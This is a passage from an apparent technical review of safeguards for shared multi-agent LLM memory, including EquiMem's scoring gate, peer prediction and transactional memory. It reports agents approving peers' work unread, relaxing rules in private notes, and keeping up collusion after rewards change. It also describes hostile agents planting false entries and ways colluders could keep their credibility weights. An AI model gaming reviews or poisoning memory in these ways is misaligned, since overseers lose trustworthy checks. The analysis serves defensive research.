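With a reward of 0.5 for each false update caught and a cost of 0.05 per check, checking benefits the auditor only if more than 10% of updates are false. A contributor that plants false updates strategically would aim for about 10%, because the auditor would check every update above that rate and none below it.

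Punishing the contributor more severely lets the auditor check less often but leaves the share of false updates at 10%. Suppose the contributor gains 1 from each false update that gets through and loses *d* for each one the auditor catches. In equilibrium, the auditor checks a fraction 1/(1 + d) of updates, which is 50% when *d* is 1 and 20% when *d* is 4. Reducing the false share requires checks that take less effort or a larger reward for catching errors. Auditors also have less incentive to check when contributors are honest and careful, because they rarely find errors. An operator could maintain that incentive by inserting known false updates and rewarding the auditors that catch them.

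Such rewards require someone to know which updates were false. Peer prediction methods are designed for cases where nobody does. According to *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), the original 2005 method rewards an agent according to how well its report predicts the report of a randomly chosen peer. Honest reporting is an equilibrium if the agents start from the same beliefs and their private evidence is related. However, there are also equilibria in which the reports contain no information, and the rewards in these can be at least as high.

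The simplest scheme pays two auditors whenever they agree, which rewards them for approving updates without reading them. If honest auditors each judge correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of updates, while auditors that approve everything unread agree on all of them and so are paid more often.

A better scheme subtracts the rate at which the two auditors' votes match on different updates, which removes the reward for always giving the same answer. Auditors that approve everything then get 0. Honest auditors get 0.18 if half of the updates are false, but only 0.034 if 5% are false, which is less than the 0.05 cost of checking. As in the inspection game, the incentive to check disappears when false updates are rare. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) points out another weakness of several such schemes. Honesty scores better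 on average, but an honest report can score below zero, while a constant answer never does.

Researchers have already applied these methods to language models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores a model's answer by how much it helps a second model predict a third model's answer. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses peer scores to reward the models that judge answers. Its guarantee assumes that the judges' reports are independent given the truth, on the grounds that they process their inputs separately. But judges that run separately can still make the same mistake, and scoring them on agreement then rewards that mistake.

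### Replacing the vote with a score

Meng and colleagues propose EquiMem, which ignores auditors' votes rather than rewarding auditors for better ones. A program compares each update with the memory, using searches the auditors already made for their own work, and calculates a score ρ between 0 and 1. The update enters the memory if ρ reaches a threshold ρ*. Meng and colleagues argue that this improves the behaviour of contributors, free-riders and colluders.

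For contributors, they set detectability equal to 1 − ρ, so a more suspicious update is less likely to pass. They then state that in equilibrium the contributor's update satisfies

D ≤ 1 / (1 + κ)

where κ is the correlation coefficient between D and 1 − ρ. They give no derivation. A correlation coefficient cannot exceed 1, so the bound can never fall below one half. In fact κ is always exactly 1 here, because D and 1 − ρ are the same number by definition.

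The commit rule already guarantees that D is at most 1 − ρ* for any committed update, so the bound adds nothing when the threshold is above 0.5 and can fail when it is lower. In the cold mug example, the threshold was 0.48, so an update that scored 0.49 would have passed with a detectability of 0.51. A contributor might well choose such an update if the update had enough influence.

The bound also limits only conflicts that the score can measure. A false entry that fits the memory perfectly has detectability near zero, so it satisfies the bound.

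The main theorem builds on this bound. It concerns the integrity gap, which is the alignment of the best possible update minus the average alignment of the update the contributor proposes in equilibrium:

G = Align(best update) − average Align(equilibrium update)

If the best available update has an alignment of 0.9 and contributors propose updates that average 0.2, the gap is 0.7. "Best" here means most consistent with the existing memory, so if the memory wrongly places customer 118 in Leeds, the best update could be another entry about Leeds. The formula also doesn't account for auditors who reject everything. If a contributor proposes an excellent update and the auditors block it, the gap is close to zero, although Meng and colleagues say it is positive in this case.

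With the score in place of votes, they bound the gap by three terms:

G ≤ C₁/(1 + κ) + C₂ × |ρ* − ρ*_best| + C₃/√b

Here C₁, C₂ and C₃ are unspecified constants, ρ*_best is the ideal threshold, and *b* is the number of auditors whose searches the program samples. The theorem has three parts.

The first is that the gap shrinks to zero as κ and *b* grow without limit and the threshold approaches the ideal. Since κ cannot exceed 1, the first term of the bound never falls below C₁/2. The theorem would make more sense if κ were something that can grow, such as the size of a penalty, but the bound would then need a new definition of κ and a proof. The third term also has a problem, because sampling more auditors does not remove the errors they share.

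The second part is that the score makes the gap strictly smaller than voting does, for any κ and any threshold above zero. The proof shows only that terms in an upper bound get smaller, and the gap itself may not. The claim also cannot hold for every threshold, because at a threshold of 0.0001 almost every update passes, just as it does when auditors approve everything unread.

According to the third part, no agent needs to be honest. However, Meng and colleagues describe the scoring program as a trusted component, and it relies on the existing memory. The outcome also still depends on the auditors. In one of the paper's examples, four of five auditors wrongly associated Alice's new job with New York and searched accordingly, so the false entry scored 0.70, above the threshold of 0.55, and was accepted. Meng and colleagues explain that the method is meant to catch manipulation by a minority,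 not errors that most agents share. That aim is reasonable but weaker than the theorem's guarantee.

The repair for free-riding works in the sense that an auditor saves nothing by neglecting its duties, since votes no longer count and the searches take no extra work. But no auditor now has to read and judge the update. The payoff also gives auditors a reason to inflate an update's score. Meng and colleagues define Align as 2ρ − 1, so an auditor whose searches raise a false update's score from 0.4 to 0.6 raises its own payoff from −0.2 to 0.2. The program picks searches at random to make this harder, but it picks from searches the auditor wrote.

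Against collusion, the program gives each auditor a credibility weight, which falls when the auditor submits an invalid search. Meng and colleagues calculate that one act of collusion costs an auditor

c + Āw̄ × βδ/(1 − β)

where Ā is the average alignment, w̄ the usual weight, δ the fraction of its weight the auditor loses and β how much it values the next round compared with this one. The amount is positive, so they conclude that honesty always pays better. But the calculation leaves out λ, the side benefit that made collusion attractive in the first place. With β = 0.9, δ = 0.1 and Āw̄ = 0.3, the loss of credibility costs 0.27, and any larger bribe would outweigh it (ignoring the small c).

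Even 0.27 overstates the penalty, because an auditor in EquiMem regains lost weight by submitting valid searches. Accounting for that recovery lowers the estimate to about 0.14. A colluder that submits well-formed searches on unrelated subjects loses no weight.

The score may still catch many false entries for reasons unrelated to equilibrium, but only experiments can show whether it does.

### How language models respond to rewards

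The analysis assumes that agents act on their payoffs. EquiMem does not retrain its models, so a payoff could influence them only through their prompts or their memory of earlier rounds. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which models of GPT-4's generation often missed the best move in simple two-player games. More recent results are mixed. Albayaydh and Zhao tested two models in an auction where bidding one's true valuation is always the best strategy. One model bid its true valuation in all 30 trials. The other did so in 3.3% of its trials, although its bids were usually close and the item still went to the right bidder every time.

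The best evidence about auditors comes from a game by Shi and colleagues, which *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used to study how agents review one another's work. Two agents each complete a task and then review the other's, over ten episodes. The rules allow an agent to accept only after reading the other's complete work log. The log runs to thousands of characters, but the agents can exchange only about 1,000, so the rules require them to always reject. However, agents earn 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was correct. If the work is correct with probability *p*, accepting it unread earns 10*p* points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − *p*). The agents solved about 87% of their tasks, so accepting earned about 8.7 points on average and rejecting earned about 1.3.

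The agents learned to follow the reward. Qwen3.6-27B never accepted without the log in the first episode, but over the ten episodes both agents accepted without it 65% of the time. Across ten models on the same tasks, this rate ranged from 14% to 85%. Claude Opus 4.6, which performed best on the tasks themselves, had a rate of 82%.

The agents usually justified breaking the rule in their private notes first. In records from the original study, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first broke it. The result is closer to approval without checking than to collusion, Luo and colleagues' term for it, because the agents need not have agreed on anything. It also differs somewhat from free-riding, because the agents could not have checked properly even with more effort.

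Penalties for accepting bad work are hard to set. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, with an extra penalty *h* for accepting bad work. Accepting unread still pays better unless

h > (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

*h* must exceed about 11 if the work is correct 87% of the time, and it must exceed 196 if the work is correct 99% of the time. As in the inspection game, more reliable contributors make it more tempting to approve work without reading it.

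Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, found that rewards start this behaviour but do not fully control it. Pairs of agents that never received a reward never both accepted without the log. Cahyono took pairs that had already started doing so and changed their incentives. The figures show how often both agents then accepted each other's work, in per cent of episodes:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
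|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, and the agents know it | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| 10-point penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty cancelled out the largest reward an acceptance could earn, so an agent that maximised its reward would have gone back to rejecting. Most agents did not, but they had only four episodes to learn. The message helped GPT-6-Luna much more than the penalty alone did, so an explanation may affect some models' behaviour more than points do. Designers cannot assume that agents will reach a new equilibrium soon after the payoffs change, especially if the agents remember how they behaved under the old payoffs.

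Training changes behaviour more reliably. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B with a reward that depended on the available evidence. With the full log, a correct verdict earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1. Without the log, rejecting earned 0 and accepting lost 1, whether or not the work was correct, so rejecting was better for every value of *p*.

After training, both agents accepted without the log in 1% of episodes, down from 65%, with no detectable loss in their own tasks. They still received the old feedback that marked their rejections as wrong. A trained agent paired with an untrained partner accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent in the same position.

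This reward depends on a program that checks whether the full log arrived, which is easier than checking whether an auditor has read and understood a memory entry's sources. When the agents could send full logs, the program still recorded the trained model as accepting correct work without a full log in 33% of its verdicts, but many of these records were mistakes because the complete log had arrived in a slightly different format.

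Apart from wiping the agents' memories, Cahyono's most effective change was to make checking possible by letting complete logs through. Agents that had been approving each other's work unread began to read the logs. When Cahyono then planted faulty work, they accepted it in only two of 135 cases, with no new penalty or retraining. For a shared memory, the equivalent would be to give auditors the source of each proposed entry along with the entry.

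## Scoring updates against the memory instead of counting votes

EquiMem decides by a calculated score instead of votes, so neither a contributor's confident tone nor an auditor's tendency to agree affects the decision. But the score measures whether an update fits the memory, not whether the update is true.

### How the program scores an update

For a memory that stores text as vectors, the program measures how crowded the memory is around each new entry and how much the update changes the auditors' search results.

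An entry that resembles many others will turn up in many searches, so a contributor seeking influence would want its entry to land in a crowded region. The program counts each new entry's neighbours, which are the stored entries at least as similar to it as a typical pair of stored entries are to each other. For an update with *K* new entries, the density score is

1 − (1/K) × Σ nₖ / (n̄ + ε)

where nₖ is the number of neighbours of new entry *k*, n̄ is the average number, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Entries in crowded regions score low.

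To measure the effect on searches, the program picks one of each auditor's pending searches at random. It compares the top five results with and without the update and calculates a distance dᵢ, which is 0 if the two lists are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Changes near the top count for more. With *n* auditors, the search score is

1 − (1/n) × Σ wᵢdᵢ

Here wᵢ is the auditor's credibility weight, between 0 and 1. A search is invalid if it is empty, malformed or not drawn from the context the auditor declared. If δ is the share of searches in that round that are invalid, the weight *w* changes as follows:

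- after an invalid search, to w(1 − δ)
- after a valid search, to w + δ(1 − w)

An auditor that submits invalid searches a fraction *p* of the time ends up with a weight of about 1 − *p*. Meng and colleagues expect an auditor that submits one invalid search to recover after a few clean rounds. But under their rule, δ is 0 in a round without invalid searches, so no weights change.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the two scores:

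ρ = √(density score × search score)

The geometric mean gives more influence to the lower score than an ordinary average does. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.5, but their geometric mean is 0.3. A good score can still make up for a moderately bad one.

### Who directed *E.T.*?

Meng and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether the directors of *Jaws* and *E.T.* were born in the same city. Steven Spielberg directed both films. One agent proposes an entry that correctly names Spielberg, born in Cincinnati, as the director of *Jaws*, but wrongly names Tobe Hooper, born in Austin, as the director of *E.T.* The agent concludes that the directors were born in different cities.

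The new entry lands among existing entries about Spielberg, where the density is 1.42 times the average, and gets a density score of 0.31. One auditor has been searching for the director of *E.T.*, and its top result names Spielberg. With the update added, the top result names Hooper instead. The distance between the two lists is 0.87, and the search score is 0.18. The overall score is

√(0.31 × 0.18) ≈ 0.24

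The threshold is 0.52, so the program rejects the entry. A language model that read only the new entry scored it 0.78 and would have accepted it. A filter for improbable text would also have accepted it, because the sentence is ordinary English.

The example explains the idea well, but its numbers do not follow from the printed formulas. With a density ratio of 1.42, the density score should be 1 − 1.42 = −0.42, which the program would raise to just above zero. An entry of average density would score 0. Since the overall score is the product of the two scores, the program would reject every true entry in an average or crowded part of the memory, whatever its effect on searches. EquiMem could hardly have done well in tests with these formulas, so the code probably uses a different one for density.

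The distance of 0.87 is also hard to reproduce. Suppose a search returns entries a, b, c, d and e, and a new entry takes first place and pushes e off the list. The old and new lists have different first entries, but they share half of their top two, two thirds of their top three, three quarters of their top four and four fifths of all five. Meng and colleagues use rank-biased overlap, which averages these shares with weights that shrink by a tenth at each step. The average is about 0.50, and the distance is one minus the average, so it is also about 0.50. A single new entry cannot change a list of five results more than that.

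The Hooper entry would still fail, with an overall score of 0.39, but the false claim that Alice works in San Francisco might pass. Meng and colleagues give that claim a density score of 0.61 and a search score of 0.26, for an overall score of 0.40, which is below the threshold of 0.51. If the search score cannot fall below 0.50, the overall score is at least 0.55, and the claim is accepted.

### A threshold that rises

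The threshold is the median score of the last 30 committed updates, or of a larger number of recent updates once the memory holds more than 900 entries. Until the program has 30 scores, it accepts every update. The Hooper entry appears in the second round of a debate, so the program could have rejected that entry only if it already had scores from earlier tasks.

Once this warm-up is over, the threshold can only stay the same or rise. Every newly committed score is at or above the current median, while the score that drops out of the window may be above or below it. (The median can dip slightly if the program averages the two middle scores.)

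Suppose the scores of honest updates are always spread evenly between 0 and 1. The threshold starts at about 0.5. After another 30 commits, every score in the window is above 0.5, so the threshold is at least about 0.75, and after 30 more it is at least about 0.88. The share of honest updates accepted falls from a half to a quarter to an eighth, although the updates are no worse. The thresholds in the worked examples lie between 0.48 and 0.55, so they don't show this rise, but it would probably occur in a store that agents use for months. Using the median of all proposed scores would stop the rise, but the program would then reject about half of all updates even if every one were true.

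Accepted entries keep their scores, which also affect retrieval. The program multiplies each entry's vector by √ρ, where ρ is the entry's score, so a score of 0.64 shortens the vector to 0.8 of its length. If later evidence changes the score, the program can adjust the length without deleting the entry. This scaling affects searches that rank entries by the dot product q · e, but not those that use cosine similarity, which divides by the vector's length. Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, applied a similar discount in their own memory system and found no clear effect on the accuracy of answers.

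### The graph version

In a graph memory, the program keeps the update in a hidden staging area until it has a score, so hostile auditors cannot see it in advance and try to block it. For each new edge (u, r, v), the program makes two checks in place of the density score. The local check finds what share of *u*'s existing edges have relations that often occur together with *r*. The path check finds what share of the existing routes from *u* to *v* support the new relation. The program combines them as

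α × local + (1 − α) × path

where α is the share of the round's new edges that have at least one supporting route. To replace the search score, the program picks a new edge at random for each auditor and checks whether it connects to the path that the auditor was already following.

In the cold mug example, the edge labeling the mug hot scores 0.12 on the local check because the memory records no heating. The edge placing the mug in the cabinet scores 0 on the path check because no route links the mug to the cabinet. The combined score is 0.05, the score from the auditors' paths is 0.21, and the overall score is 0.10, below the threshold of 0.48.

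Meng and colleagues say that α shifts the weight towards whichever check has more evidence, but the printed formula does the opposite. If every new edge has a supporting route, α is 1 and the path check has no weight. If no new edge has one, the path check gets all the weight and the score is 0. The first fact about a person or object that is new to the graph also always scores 0, because that person or object has no existing edges or routes.

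### Results on four benchmarks

Meng and colleagues mostly tested groups of six agents running on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a small model. Besides LoCoMo and ALFWorld, they used HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They tried three frameworks for organising the debate (AutoGen, MacNet and DyLAN), two memories that use vectors (Voyager and MemoryBank) and two that use graphs (AriGraph and G-Memory).

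The table gives average scores over five runs for MacNet with MemoryBank. Each benchmark uses its own measure, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Safeguard | HotpotQA | LoCoMo | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory at all | 28.6 | 19.8 | 47.3 | 23.5 |
| Memory, with only a prompt to use it safely | 33.6 | 20.7 | 48.9 | 24.2 |
| Language-model audit | 41.4 | 22.8 | 60.3 | 31.8 |
| Filter for improbable text | 41.8 | 29.4 | 57.2 | 25.6 |
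| A-MemGuard | 44.5 | 32.7 | 58.5 | 39.6 |
| EquiMem | 56.1 | 38.8 | 66.0 | 55.0 |
| EquiMem without the density score | 48.3 | 33.1 | 51.8 | 43.7 |
| EquiMem without the search score | 44.5 | 20.7 | 59.8 | 45.2 |
| EquiMem without credibility weights | 52.1 | 34.5 | 62.2 | 49.4 |

EquiMem came first in all 48 combinations of benchmark, framework and memory, beating the next-best safeguard by 1.6 to 15.4 points. Its scores in this table had standard deviations of 5.9 to 10.9 points across runs, so the small leads mean little individually, but a lead in every combination is harder to put down to chance. The search score mattered more there for answering questions, and the density score mattered more for household tasks and shopping.

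The method also adds little time. On HotpotQA with MemoryBank, it added 0.9 seconds per task (3.3%), compared with 16.5 seconds for the language-model audit and 25.8 for A-MemGuard. Meng and colleagues report an overhead under 5%, which holds for groups of four or six agents, but they measured 5.5% with ten.

Some other claims in the EquiMem paper are also stronger than its tables support. The paper says EquiMem ranks first with every model tested, but it came first in 22 of 24 comparisons across three models. Both exceptions were with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B on G-Memory, where the filter for improbable text scored 59.4 to EquiMem's 59.0 on LoCoMo and 70.8 to 69.0 on ALFWorld. The paper also calls six agents the best group size, but groups of ten did slightly better on all four benchmarks.

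Removing one part of EquiMem can erase its advantage over unprotected memory, although the EquiMem paper says it stays clearly ahead even without its most important part. In the table above, EquiMem without the search score only equals unprotected memory on LoCoMo. On HotpotQA with G-Memory and MacNet, it scored 35.4 without the path check, just below the 35.6 of unprotected memory.

Meng and colleagues report that removing the credibility weights lowered scores by 2 to 6 points, yet in one combination the score fell by 10.9, from 57.9 to 47.0. These losses are puzzling because the tests had no hostile agents, and Meng and colleagues expect honest agents to submit few invalid searches. The weights should therefore hardly have changed, and removing them should have made little difference. Either the agents submitted many invalid searches, or something else changed when the weights were removed.

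EquiMem's early lead is also puzzling. On LoCoMo with MemoryBank, it was 10.1 points ahead of unprotected memory after one round of debate and 18.1 points ahead after five. The program can compare first-round updates with the conversation, which is in memory from the start, but it should still have accepted every update in that round unless it had kept scores from earlier tasks.

The tests measure only how well the agents did their tasks, not how many false entries got in or how many true ones were kept out, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from keeping out false entries. The language-model audit was also at a disadvantage because the model received the proposed update but not the memory. If it had received the stored entry that names Spielberg, it might have detected the contradiction. The results are therefore better evidence for comparing updates with the memory than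 for using a formula instead of a language model to make the comparison.

### One to three hostile agents out of six

Meng and colleagues also made one, two or three of the six agents hostile. In one test, hostile contributors proposed false entries written to look harmless. In another, hostile auditors supported a false entry with misleading searches. EquiMem's scores fell by 2% to 5% with one hostile agent and by 9% to 16% with three. With three, scores for the language-model audit and the filter for improbable text fell by 19% to 35%, often below the scores of agents with no memory.

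These are good results, but the comparison leaves out A-MemGuard, which was usually the strongest competitor on vector memories. Meng and colleagues say the attackers adapt to whichever defence they face, but for graph memories their procedure is designed to produce edges that fail EquiMem's path check. The test confirms that the path check catches the kind of error it was built for, which a well-informed attacker would avoid.

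Meng and colleagues attribute much of this resistance to the credibility weights and report that a single hostile auditor's weight drops below 0.1 within a few rounds. By their formula, if one of five auditors submits an invalid search every time, its weight falls from 1 to 0.33 after five rounds and takes 11 rounds to drop below 0.1. The longest debates they report lasted five rounds, so the weight would have to carry over from one task to the next to fall that low.

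In a vector memory, reducing a colluding auditor's weight to zero also doesn't remove its effect on the score. Suppose three honest auditors' searches each show a distance of 0.5, while two colluders' searches show no change. The search score is 1 − 1.5/5 = 0.70. If the colluders' weights fall to zero, the score is still 0.70, because they already contributed zero to the sum and the formula still divides by five. Dividing by the total weight would lower the score to 0.50, the score from the three honest searches alone. In the graph version, an auditor with no weight counts as one whose path fails to connect, so it lowers the score of every update, true or false.

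### False entries that pass and true ones that fail

When the memory is almost empty, the program has nothing to compare an update with. Meng and colleagues give the example of an entry stating that *Interstellar* came out in 2014 and *The Martian* in 2015. The memory held two unrelated entries, so the new one had no neighbours, changed no search results, and got a perfect score of 1. The dates were right, but the entry would have got the same score with wrong dates.

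If most of the first 30 scores are close to 1, the threshold will also start close to 1 and can hardly fall from there. The program would then reject most updates just as the memory became large enough for the comparison to be meaningful.

A false entry can also be accepted when most auditors share the misconception behind it, as when four of five associated Alice's new job with New York. Meng and colleagues suggest mixing models from different developers. Their explanation of the failure, that the false entry matched the auditors' searches and so disturbed them little, does not fit the formula for vector memories. An entry that closely matches a search will usually move to the top of its results, which is a large disturbance and should lower the score.

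The formula gives its best search scores to entries that nobody is looking for. If all the auditors are working on customer 118, a false entry about customer 204's refund will leave their search results unchanged. If few stored entries resemble it, its density score will also be high. The false entry can then get in easily and be retrieved by the first agent that asks about customer 204.

In a graph, a synonym can make a true entry fail, as when the entry placing the apple "inside" the fridge scored only 0.08. Meng and colleagues expect this problem to fade as "inside" and "located_in" appear together more often. But the program learns from edges already in the graph, and it rejects the edges it would need to learn that the two relations are compatible. It may learn this only if enough of these edges enter the graph during the warm-up.

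### Consistency as a stand-in for truth

The most serious limit is that a correction can score as badly as the error it would replace. Suppose the memory already holds the false entry about Hooper, and an agent proposes the true one about Spielberg. The true entry pushes the false one off the top of the search results, just as the false entry displaced the true one in the original example. The two updates can score the same because the distance between two lists is the same whichever comes first.

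The same thing happens when customer 118 moves from Leeds to Bristol. Even if the memory accepts the new address, the discount at retrieval can count against it. Suppose a search gives the Leeds entry a similarity of 0.88 and the Bristol entry 0.87, and their scores of 0.81 and 0.64 give discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8. The discount widens the old address's narrow lead, with Leeds at 0.88 × 0.9 = 0.79 and Bristol at 0.87 × 0.8 = 0.70.

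Consistency with the memory is a better guide to truth when the facts rarely change. The director of *E.T.* will stay the same, so if the memory is mostly right, an entry that contradicts it is probably wrong. Addresses do change. Suppose 100 address updates arrive, of which 93 repeat what the memory holds, five report real moves and two are mistakes. Rejecting every update that contradicts the memory keeps out the two mistakes but also the five corrections, which leaves five old addresses in place. EquiMem improved scores on ALFWorld, where objects constantly move and change, so it cannot have blocked every useful change. But nobody has measured how many corrections it rejects.

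A false entry may also agree with all the available evidence. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, set up teams of six agents that wrote to one store, and gave some of the agents false source documents. They did not test EquiMem, but tested A-MemGuard's consistency check as a filter on new entries. With agents running on Claude Opus 5, the check rejected about half of all proposed entries, including a third of the true ones but none of the false ones. Every false entry came with a source that supported it.

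Meng and colleagues name the scoring program as EquiMem's trusted component. It runs as a separate process that the agents cannot alter. This design shifts trust from the agents to other parts of the system. The score is useful only if the existing memory is mostly right, the embedding model places related texts close together, and the program has an accurate record of the auditors' searches. If the memory is a graph, its edges must also be extracted accurately from text.

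### Storing the disagreement

Khan and colleagues tested a related gate on a graph memory built from LoCoMo conversations, with three agents running on gpt-oss-120b. Like EquiMem, the gate used the median of committed scores as its threshold. It scored a new edge by whether the memory already contained the things the edge joined, how closely they were connected, whether the relation was compatible, and how credible the writer was, with a penalty for contradictions. It did not use auditors' searches.

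Khan and colleagues planted 122 false edges, each contradicting a true one. The gate rejected none of them, and after three repairs it rejected three. Every planted edge used names that the graph already contained, whereas only 53% of the true answers did. A check that rewards familiar names therefore scores these false edges above a true fact that mentions something new. EquiMem's graph version also rewards existing connections, so it may share this weakness, although the auditors' paths give it more evidence. Khan and colleagues conclude that a gate should compare a new entry with the stored entry it would replace, and they see this as a reason to score updates against the memory, as EquiMem does.

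Their gate also lowered F1, which measures how closely an answer matches the words of the correct one, by 7.5 points out of 100. It rejected only three updates, but it marked old entries as out of date 123 times because a new entry contradicted them, and some of those old entries were true.

Showing agents both sides of a contradiction worked much better. In one condition, the memory passed on only its top-ranked version of a disputed fact. In the other, it passed on every version it had retrieved, each with its writer, trust score and number of supporting entries. The amount of text was about the same in both. On the 122 questions with a planted contradiction, showing every retrieved version raised F1 from 11.6 to 45.6 and reduced successful attacks from 22 to seven. The planted entries had later dates than the true ones, so a rule that always preferred the newest entry would have chosen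 the false one.

Li and colleagues found a similar benefit from keeping a true entry beside a false one. When an agent had to rely on the shared memory alone, and it held one false entry and no true one, the agent repeated the falsehood in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. When a true entry stood beside the false one, the agent gave only the false answer in 15% of cases and both answers in another 29%. Wrongly rejecting a correction is therefore especially harmful, because it leaves the old error in memory without a true entry beside it.

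The evidence for showing both versions is still narrow. Khan and colleagues used one model and questions whose answer was a single name or thing, and Li and colleagues observed the benefit only in scenarios where an authoritative source later confirmed the truth. The approach also requires that the memory contain the true entry and that the search retrieve it. When Khan and colleagues limited each search to 40 edges, it retrieved the planted contradiction for only 12 of 51 questions, and the gain in F1 across all 51 was 8.4 points instead of 34.

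## Treating a write as provisional until it is safe to act on: MemTX

EquiMem decides once whether to admit an entry, and other agents can then act on it immediately. If the decision was wrong, an agent may have issued a refund or sent an email before anyone notices. Databases have long separated writing data from accepting it, and MemTX, published in July 2026, brings that separation to shared memory. It also adds a check before an agent does something irreversible, and a way to repair whatever agents derived from an entry that turns out to be wrong.

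### How an honest agent can erase a correction

A transaction is a group of reads and writes that a database treats as one unit. Committing the transaction makes all its changes visible together, and rolling it back discards them all. A snapshot is a view of the data as it was when the transaction began, so later changes by others do not alter it. Isolation rules determine how much of other transactions' unfinished work a transaction can read.

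*Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies the idea to an agent's whole task. The transaction commits only if it meets the task's conditions and breaks no rules. Otherwise the system rolls back its effects or compensates for them. Compensation is necessary because rollback can't undo effects outside the database. For example, after an agent has sent a refund, the company can only ask for the money back.

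Language models make an old database problem worse because they take seconds or minutes between reading and writing. Suppose two honest agents are working on customer 118's profile:

1. Agent A reads version 6, which gives her address as Leeds, and starts adding a note about delivery times.
2. While A's model is generating text, agent B reads the customer's email and commits version 7, which gives her address as Bristol.
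3. A finishes and saves the whole profile, including the new note and the Leeds address.

Version 8 now has the right note and the wrong address, and the store reports no error.

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, calls the underlying problem stale generation. Suppose one agent reads an item at time r₁ and commits its work at time w₁, while another agent changes the item at time w₂. Stale generation occurs if

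r₁ < w₂ < w₁

and the value the first agent read differs from the one the second agent wrote. In Khan's example, an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and begins drafting a flight reservation. The user moves the trip to 21 June in the meantime, and the agent books the 14th.

A snapshot alone doesn't prevent this, because the profile can change after agent A reads it. The store also has to check, at the commit, that nobody has changed what A read. This is called optimistic concurrency control, and *Beyond Memory* (2026) describes a related system that builds on it. The alternative is to lock the profile so that B has to wait. In Khan's tests, checking at the commit added about 8% to token use on one workload. Locking multiplied token use by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

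Such losses occur in real software. Khan had four agents add their next steps to one memory block in Letta, a system for agents with lasting memory. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared. In ByteDance's deer-flow, users saw a to-do list vanish at the end of a run because a later step had overwritten it with an empty value.

It is less clear how often stale generation itself occurs. Khan found no cases in 600 existing records of agent runs, though most of those runs did not involve agents reading and rewriting the same data. Stale information doesn't always affect the outcome. When Khan reran agents with the current value, a reviewing agent changed its decision in all 43 cases, an engineering agent in 18 of 33, and an editing agent in none of 100.

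### What the proofs about concurrency cover

Even a write that was up to date when it was committed can become unsupported later if something it depends on is withdrawn. Suppose a planner commits a plan, an executor acts on it and stores the result, and a supervisor then retracts the plan. Khan calls this a causal cascade and built a runtime that, when an operation is aborted, also aborts everything that depends on it.

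Khan ran 200 sessions of this kind on each of three models. Supervisors retracted a plan in none of the sessions on Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.5% of those on GPT-4o-mini and 44.5% of those on Llama 3.2. In all 120 sessions with a retraction, a runtime without cascading aborts left the executor's result in place, while Khan's removed it. Both outcomes follow from how the runtimes work, so the test shows that cascading aborts run with real agents, but not how often agents need them.

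The stronger evidence is 274 proof steps that Khan checked with Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust programs. They prove, among other things, that two of Khan's stores rule out stale generation and that the cascading runtime never leaves a surviving operation dependent on an aborted one. The proofs rely on Verus and its standard library, on two assumptions about how the program encodes names and empty values, and on the locks that stop parts of the program from interfering with one another.

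Khan also assumes that no agent is hostile. The proofs cover the order and dependence of writes, not their content, so an agent can commit a lie at the right moment and still meet their conditions.

Agents can also carry out correct steps in the wrong order. LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, runs the tool calls from one model turn at the same time. In a test with simulated tools and delays, Khan asked GPT-4o-mini to set up a database and then direct live traffic to it. The model listed the calls in the right order, but in 22 of 30 turns they took effect in a different order, sometimes sending traffic to a database that did not exist yet. The transcript still showed the right order, so an auditor reading it would have found nothing wrong. Running the calls one at a time removed the problem.

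### A current memory and an out-of-date plan

An agent can hold the latest version of every entry and still act on old information. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) gives the example of a planner that writes a shipping plan from version 3 of a requirement. A cancellation then produces version 4, but nobody rewrites the plan. Another agent retrieves the latest plan and the latest requirement, follows the plan, and ships the cancelled order.

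Their system, PlanFence, compares three versions of each input *x* to the plan: F(x), which the plan used; C(x), which the agent now holds; and H(x), which the owner of that data currently has. An ordinary freshness check asks only whether C(x) = H(x). In the example, both are version 4, so the check passes. PlanFence lets the action go ahead only if

F(x) = C(x) = H(x)

for every input the application has declared relevant. Here F(x) is version 3, so the agent has to make a new plan. It gets one attempt before PlanFence blocks the action.

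To find F(x), PlanFence follows links stored with the plan back to the records the planner used. Without the information these links provide, a checker can miss changed requirements. When Chen and colleagues gave an existing checking program only the log of the agent that had inherited the plan, it detected none of 30 changed requirements. It detected all 30 when they added the versions the plan was based on.

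They then ran 30 live tasks with teams of five agents on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, changing the requirement once after the planning stage. One system refreshed the executor's memory only after the executor had chosen its action, and the executor acted on the old plan every time. With an earlier refresh, the executor adapted its action in 28 tasks, but none ended correctly because the auditor was still reading the old requirement and undid the work. PlanFence completed all 30 tasks correctly, as did a central store that kept the same links.

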